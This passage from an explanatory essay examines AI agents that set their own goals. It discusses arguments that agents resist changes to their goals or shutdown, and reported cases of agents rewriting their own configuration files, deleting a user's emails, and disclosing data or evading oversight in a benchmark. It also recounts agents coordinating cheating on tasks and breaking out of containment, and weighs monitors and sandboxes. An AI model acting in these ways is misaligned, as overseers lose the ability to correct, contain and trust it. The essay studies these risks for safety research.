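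She now ranks the same two careers differently, and she can give a reason that predicts a difficult choice. If she found that she hardly ever saw her patients, we would expect her to look for a different post. By contrast, a lawyer who becomes a nurse because her firm has closed and the hospital pays best is applying her old standard to new circumstances. Another might leave out of boredom and think of a nobler reason afterwards.

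The first lawyer's goal can count as her own under all three accounts. She endorses it, nobody bypassed her judgement, and it grew out of her own experience. Under the regress argument, the goal still isn't hers, because she never chose to be someone whom a kind nurse could impress. But no one could meet that requirement, and it has nothing to do with how well she considered her decision. This is a good reason to reject the second premise, and to require of an AI system only what we would require of the lawyer.

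## What self-set goals mean for AI alignment

AI alignment is the work of building systems that reliably do what people intend. Autotelic agents make this harder because nobody intended their particular goals. When the lawyer became a nurse, her old firm could replace her, but if an AI system running a hospital pharmacy changed how it chose its goals, patients might suffer before anyone noticed. How much harder alignment becomes depends on what changes in an agent when it adopts a new goal.

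### One robot, three kinds of change

Suppose a family has a robot whose assigned job is to clean the kitchen. In the afternoons it is free to choose its own projects, and it picks the ones where it is learning fastest. One afternoon the family finds it stacking wine glasses on the table. At least three changes could have led to this.

| What changed | Why the robot is stacking glasses | What an overseer would need to check |
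|---|---|---|
| The robot has a new instrumental subgoal | It has to clear a shelf before dusting it | Whether this is a safe way to clear the shelf, and whether the robot stops if the family cancels the dusting |
| It has a new goal under the same selection standard | It has been getting better at stacking glasses | Which other goals learning progress could lead it to in this house |
| It has a new selection standard | It now picks whatever keeps people in the room, and people come to watch | How it now ranks all its goals, what caused the change, and whether the family can reverse it |

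The subgoal is the easiest to check because it belongs to a single plan, which the family can cancel.

If the robot chose to stack glasses because that goal offered the most learning progress, taking the glasses away might not help. If its recent progress is 0.20 at stacking glasses, 0.15 at balancing knives and 0.05 at folding towels, it will turn to the knives once the glasses are gone. The family has to consider every goal that might rank highly by this standard, but as long as the standard stays the same, they can use the robot's success rates to predict its choices.

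Predictions based on an agent's old standard for choosing goals are useless once it adopts a new one. A robot whose goal is to attract an audience might fold towels if people admire its folding, or it might start a small fire because that also draws attention.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) describe a possible real case in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. An agent run with the open-source software OpenClaw reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own SOUL.md file, and nobody noticed the effect on its behaviour for two weeks. The island agents also had a SOUL.md file, which described their character.

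The OpenClaw agent changed its selection standard if it wrote something like "prefer tasks that save money", which would change how it ranks its goals. An instruction like "check the calendar before replying" would just be a new method. Sheth and colleagues add that OpenClaw users can now install "Self-Evolve" skills, which let an agent rewrite its own configuration, prompts and memory without asking.

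### Why an agent might protect its goals

The family may want to undo a change that the robot would rather keep. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the system values it, so it expresses the system's final goals. Omohundro called this protection a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

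*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that someone wants to modify so that it also plays checkers. The robot would resist, because it would end up playing less chess. Suppose it now plays chess for ten hours a day and would play for only six after the change. It has to judge the change by its current goal, and because it does not value checkers yet, four hours of checkers would not make up for the lost chess.

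In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate goals would help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this thesis instrumental convergence. One such goal is staying in operation, since a chess-playing robot can't play once someone switches it off. Another is for an agent to keep its current final goals, though Bostrom expects agents to change their subgoals routinely as they learn more.

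In exceptional cases, an agent's present goals give it a reason to change them. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, so that others will trust it enough to make deals. It might already have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that is motivated by compassion. Or it might delete part of a goal that is unlikely ever to matter enough to justify the resources needed to store it. Omohundro gives the example of a very poor system that accepts payment for promoting a marketer's products.

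An autotelic agent may change goals every few minutes without changing how it chooses them. The household robot, for example, can switch from glasses to towels while still choosing by learning progress. By that standard, replacing a goal it has mastered with a new one is an improvement, but choosing goals for tidiness instead would be a loss, because the robot would learn less. So it might let the family take away any particular project and still resist a change to how it picks projects. A family that tested it only by taking away the glasses could wrongly conclude that it accepts correction.

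The argument assumes that the agent can foresee a change to its standard and plan to prevent it. Many existing autotelic agents cannot. In MAGELLAN, for example, a separate component calculates learning progress, and the policy that acts receives only the chosen goal, so it cannot foresee a change to its standard. A language-model agent that can read and edit a description of its own standard is better able to defend it.

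An agent whose standard was a vague phrase like "be curious" might also have little reason to protect its goals from change. Bostrom remarks that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. The agent's goals could drift in the same way. It would be easier for its developers to correct, but also easier for anyone else with access to alter, and the developers' safety checks would go out of date sooner.

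### Which agents would be dangerous?

A robot that defends its wine-glass project is a nuisance. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has described the kind of agent that could pose a much larger threat, using six abilities:

- **Self-awareness:** it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- **Planning:** it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
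- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- **Scale:** its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- **Coherence:** its parts all work towards the plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

Ngo treats each ability as a matter of degree and the list as a starting point, not a complete definition. The agent's goals also matter, since an agent with all six abilities might never seek power if its goal were to remain subordinate to people.

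The household robot is flexible and can plan a little, but its goals are small. Controlling the electricity grid would not help it stack glasses by four o'clock. However, small, short-lived goals may not be enough to make an autotelic agent safe, because the standard it uses to select them can be larger in scale. A standard such as learning progress has no natural end point. A robot that planned to maximise it over decades would have a reason to stay switched on, and to acquire more computing power and more places to explore. A designer could reduce this risk by making the standard short-sighted, so that the robot considers only what it can learn this afternoon.

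Some arguments that advanced AI will have goals do not consider abilities like those Ngo describes. They hold that a sufficiently intelligent agent will behave as though it were maximising expected utility, because others could otherwise exploit its inconsistent preferences. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objects that this shows very little, since any behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose a broken robot only twitches. We can assign a value of 1 to the exact series of twitches it makes and 0 to every other possible history. The robot then maximises its utility perfectly, but we have learned nothing about what it will do next and have no reason to think it would resist repair.

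Shah accepts that a system which explicitly represents and maximises a utility function would usually behave as if it had goals. Other researchers answer the objection by counting a utility function as a goal only if it is fairly simple and predicts behaviour better than a mechanical explanation does. The household robot passes this test, because anyone who knows its standard can predict that it will lose interest in the glasses once it has mastered them. Engineers can also find the standard in the robot's program. They cannot do this with a language model, so a claim that one will defend its goals needs evidence from its behaviour or internal workings.

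### Testing an agent that has no task

The lack of a task makes an autotelic agent hard to test for safety as well as for skill. Sheth and colleagues argue that most safety methods assume a fixed objective and a model that stays much the same after testing. Their own subject is open-ended AI, which keeps producing things that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn to understand. They define the risk of a future product A, as estimated at time t, as

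R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where h(A) is the harm it does, M_t is what the observer knows at time t, and E means the expected value. The observer accepts a product if its estimated risk is no higher than some limit. Suppose the family sets the limit at 0.03, and in March estimates the risk at 0.001 for folding towels, 0.02 for stacking glasses and 0.05 for balancing knives. Approving the robot because it folds towels safely would be a mistake, since it may later turn to the knives.

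This is what Sheth and colleagues mean by a failure of safety certification. Their formula uses the observer's knowledge in March for both estimates, so the family could have foreseen the trouble with the knives if they had thought about it. A harder case would be a goal that had never occurred to them, or one whose risk they badly underestimated.

A list of forbidden goals would never be complete, because people let agents set their own goals partly to get ideas that nobody has had. Under the definition of open-endedness that Sheth and colleagues use, an observer who stops learning will always encounter some of the system's later products that are harder to predict. They conclude that unpredictability is essential to open-ended AI.

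Unpredictable behaviour can be harmless. A robot that could only draw on paper might surprise the family for years without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues would allow more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics.

Curiosity adds a difficulty of its own, because measures such as learning progress and novelty take no account of harm. A designer could subtract a penalty:

score = |LP| − λ × H

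where LP is learning progress, H is the estimated risk and λ (lambda) sets how heavily the risk counts. With λ at 3, the glasses score 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14, the towels about 0.05 and the knives 0. If the family took the glasses away, the robot would now turn to the towels. But the estimate of H is likely to be worst for the most original goals, since nobody has any experience of them. Someone also has to choose λ, which means deciding how much risk the robot's learning is worth.

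An agent can lose even a clear rule from its memory. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's emails, although it had been told to ask before acting. As the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed it and dropped the instruction, and the user could not stop the agent remotely. The agent was pursuing an assigned task, so the failure came from its memory rather than from setting its own goals. But an autotelic agent that ran for months would rely on its memory at least as much.

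### Harm without a harmful request

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents would do harmful things without being asked. They combined five motives, such as taking shortcuts and avoiding oversight, with five kinds of harmful action, such as deception and disclosing private data. They used language models to write 100 scenarios for each of the 25 combinations, and kept the 1,396 that passed their quality checks.

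In each scenario, the agent has a role, a problem, some tools and at least one safe way to respond, and nobody asks it to do anything harmful. In one, an AI system called Lyra summarises patient records for a hospital with more patients than it can handle. A doctor is pressing a nurse for the next summary, and Lyra has a tool for sending files to an outside service. The harmful response is to send the patients' records to that service to get them processed faster.

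Across 21 models, the agents took the harmful action in 20.9% of scenarios on average, and at least considered it in 24.8%. Claude 4.5 had the lowest rate, 10.7%, and the small model Qwen3 1.7B had the highest, 25.6%. The rate was 26.0% in scenarios about shortcuts and 15.8% in those about resisting shutdown. It varied much more by type of harm, from 41.5% for disclosing sensitive data to 0.3% for blackmail. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the responses. People checked 60 cases and agreed with GPT-4o about whether the agent had taken the harmful action in 95% of them.

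The agents often seemed able to recognize that their harmful actions were unethical. When Chen and colleagues described the harmful actions to GPT-4.1 and asked whether they were ethical, it approved of only 3.25%. But it took the harmful action 20% of the time when it had to act in the scenarios itself.

Simple defences did not help much. Telling GPT-4.1 to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour reduced the rate of harmful actions from 20% to 17%. The instruction prevented them in about 8% of scenarios but led to new ones in about 5%. A separate safety filter flagged 1.5% of the cases, and most of those were false alarms.

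Agents in ordinary use probably misbehave less often than this, since Chen and colleagues designed every scenario to give the agent an opportunity and a reason to do harm. They call the problem "intrinsic" because it arises without malicious input, but GPT-4.1 took the harmful action in 25.75% of scenarios when the prompt described it as tolerant of risk, compared with 17% when described as averse to risk. The motives are labels for the scenarios, so they do not show why an agent acted as it did.

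The study bears on self-set goals only indirectly. Lyra's job is to summarise records, and sending them to an outside service would be a new instrumental subgoal. The results show that agents can choose harmful means to a harmless assigned goal, but not what final goals they would set for themselves. In a slightly more relevant comparison over 400 scenarios, GPT-4.1 took the harmful action 19.5% of the time when the prompt described it as flexible or creative and 19.25% when it described it as meticulous, a difference of one scenario. Describing the model as creative therefore did not make it noticeably more likely to take the harmful action, at least when it had an assigned task.

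### Teaching an agent what to want

A family might teach the robot to prefer something else, as they would a child who plays with the glasses. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) recommend this approach in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*. They accept that an agent which decided everything for itself, without regard for people's needs or ethics, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They want agents that still set their own goals but let people influence how they represent goals and which ones they pick.

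Language is one way to do this. IMAGINE's partner, for example, can guide it by describing some of the things it does and ignoring others. The family could comment whenever the robot picked up a plastic cup and keep quiet about the glasses.

Sigaud and colleagues also describe a more direct method called Help Me Explore. An agent learns to arrange five blocks, while a tutor program keeps a map of the arrangements the agent has discovered. The tutor sets an arrangement at the edge of the map as a goal. If the agent succeeds, the tutor sets a new one that the agent can reach by moving a single block. The agent stores both goals and can practise them later by itself. It learned best when the tutor set the goals in a moderate share of the episodes, rather than in all or none of them.

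These experiments studied learning, not safety, and the agent pursued whatever the tutor suggested. Sigaud and colleagues say that a more realistic agent would need to weigh its own goals against other people's. Teaching an agent particular goals also doesn't change its criterion for choosing among them. A robot that has learned to use plastic cups will still choose whatever it is getting better at, which could later be handling knives. To prevent this, the family would have to give it feedback on how it selects goals, which Sigaud and colleagues mention as a question for future research. The family would also have to monitor who else teaches the robot, since a visitor could encourage it to play with the knives.

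### Sandboxes and limits

The robot could instead explore somewhere it cannot cause damage. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that self-directed play can conflict with following instructions and could weaken people's control over agents. They think an agent should play only where appropriate and follow instructions strictly everywhere else. They offer the island's software as a suitable place, since it cuts each agent off from the internet and from other agents' runs, and records everything so that people can replay it.

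A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do while exploring, but does not show how the agent would behave outside it. Nobody else lives on the island, so we cannot tell whether an agent would look out for people before throwing a rock. Agents may also behave differently when they believe a situation is real. GPT-4.1 took the harmful action in 21.25% of Chen and colleagues' scenarios when told they were real, and in 18.75% when told they were simulated. The gap is only ten scenarios in 400, but it suggests that good behaviour in a sandbox could make an agent look safer than it is.

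Sheth and colleagues suggest further measures as directions for research, not complete solutions. Automatic monitors that are cheap to run could screen everything an agent does and pass doubtful cases to a better monitor or a person. Designers could keep exploration close to behaviour they know is safe, limit how much each new product differs from the last, and set some rules that always apply. Developers would also have to repeat their safety tests as the agent changes.

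Most of these measures would help with new goals. For example, the family could start the robot on unbreakable objects and approve each new kind before the robot used it. To protect the standard, they would need to control who can change it. An instruction not to edit the standard, like the one in the island agents' file, may not be enough, because an agent can ignore it. It would be safer to store the household robot's standard where the robot cannot change it, and to record every attempt to do so. This would work less well for a language model, because training also shapes its preferences, and no file contains all of them.

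Speed, novelty and safety have to be traded off against one another only once easy precautions run out. If the family replaced the wine glasses with plastic ones, the robot's projects would be safer and could be just as quick and original. Sheth and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that improving any two of the three makes the third worse.

### Should AI pursue only assigned goals?

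Many of these problems would disappear if the robot did only the jobs it was given. It would clean the kitchen and then stop. The family could judge it by the state of the kitchen, and cancelling a job should end any subgoals that served it. Ngo thinks most safety researchers would favour building less agentic systems first and using them to help align more agentic ones later.

But agents can develop harmful subgoals even when people assign their final goals. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated an incident in which OpenAI had unintentionally given agents tasks that they could not solve legitimately. More than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds broke out of the environment meant to contain them. They also worked to get better internet access because it might be useful in general, much as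 instrumental convergence predicts.

We might also miss discoveries. Hughes and colleagues argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that AI cannot become superhuman without open-endedness. They add that researchers must work on safety at the same time, and that nobody should try to build a powerful open-ended system that still has the safety problems they list. But AI has come a long way by working on assigned problems. In November 2026, it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question mathematicians had been asking since 1859. We would mainly lose answers to questions nobody has thought to ask, and the value of those answers is hard to estimate.

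A ban on self-set goals would also be hard to define, because assignments can be very broad. A robot told to wash the floor has little to decide, but one told to keep the house in good order could mend a shelf, throw away old letters or rearrange the nursery, and it would need a standard for choosing between them. Ngo expects economic pressure to favour agentic systems, since AI that does broad tasks is more useful if it can find its own ways of doing them. A ban would therefore have to limit how broad an assignment can be, or systems could still set their own goals while carrying it out.

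One compromise would be to let agents set their own goals only while they practise. ULEE, the system trained in simulated grid worlds, already works this way. The household robot could spend its afternoons practising in a simulated kitchen and use only the resulting skills in the real one. The family would still have to check how it did its assigned jobs, but not what goals it might set for itself in their kitchen. Separating practice from work would be harder for a language-model agent, because the same model chooses the goals and does the work.
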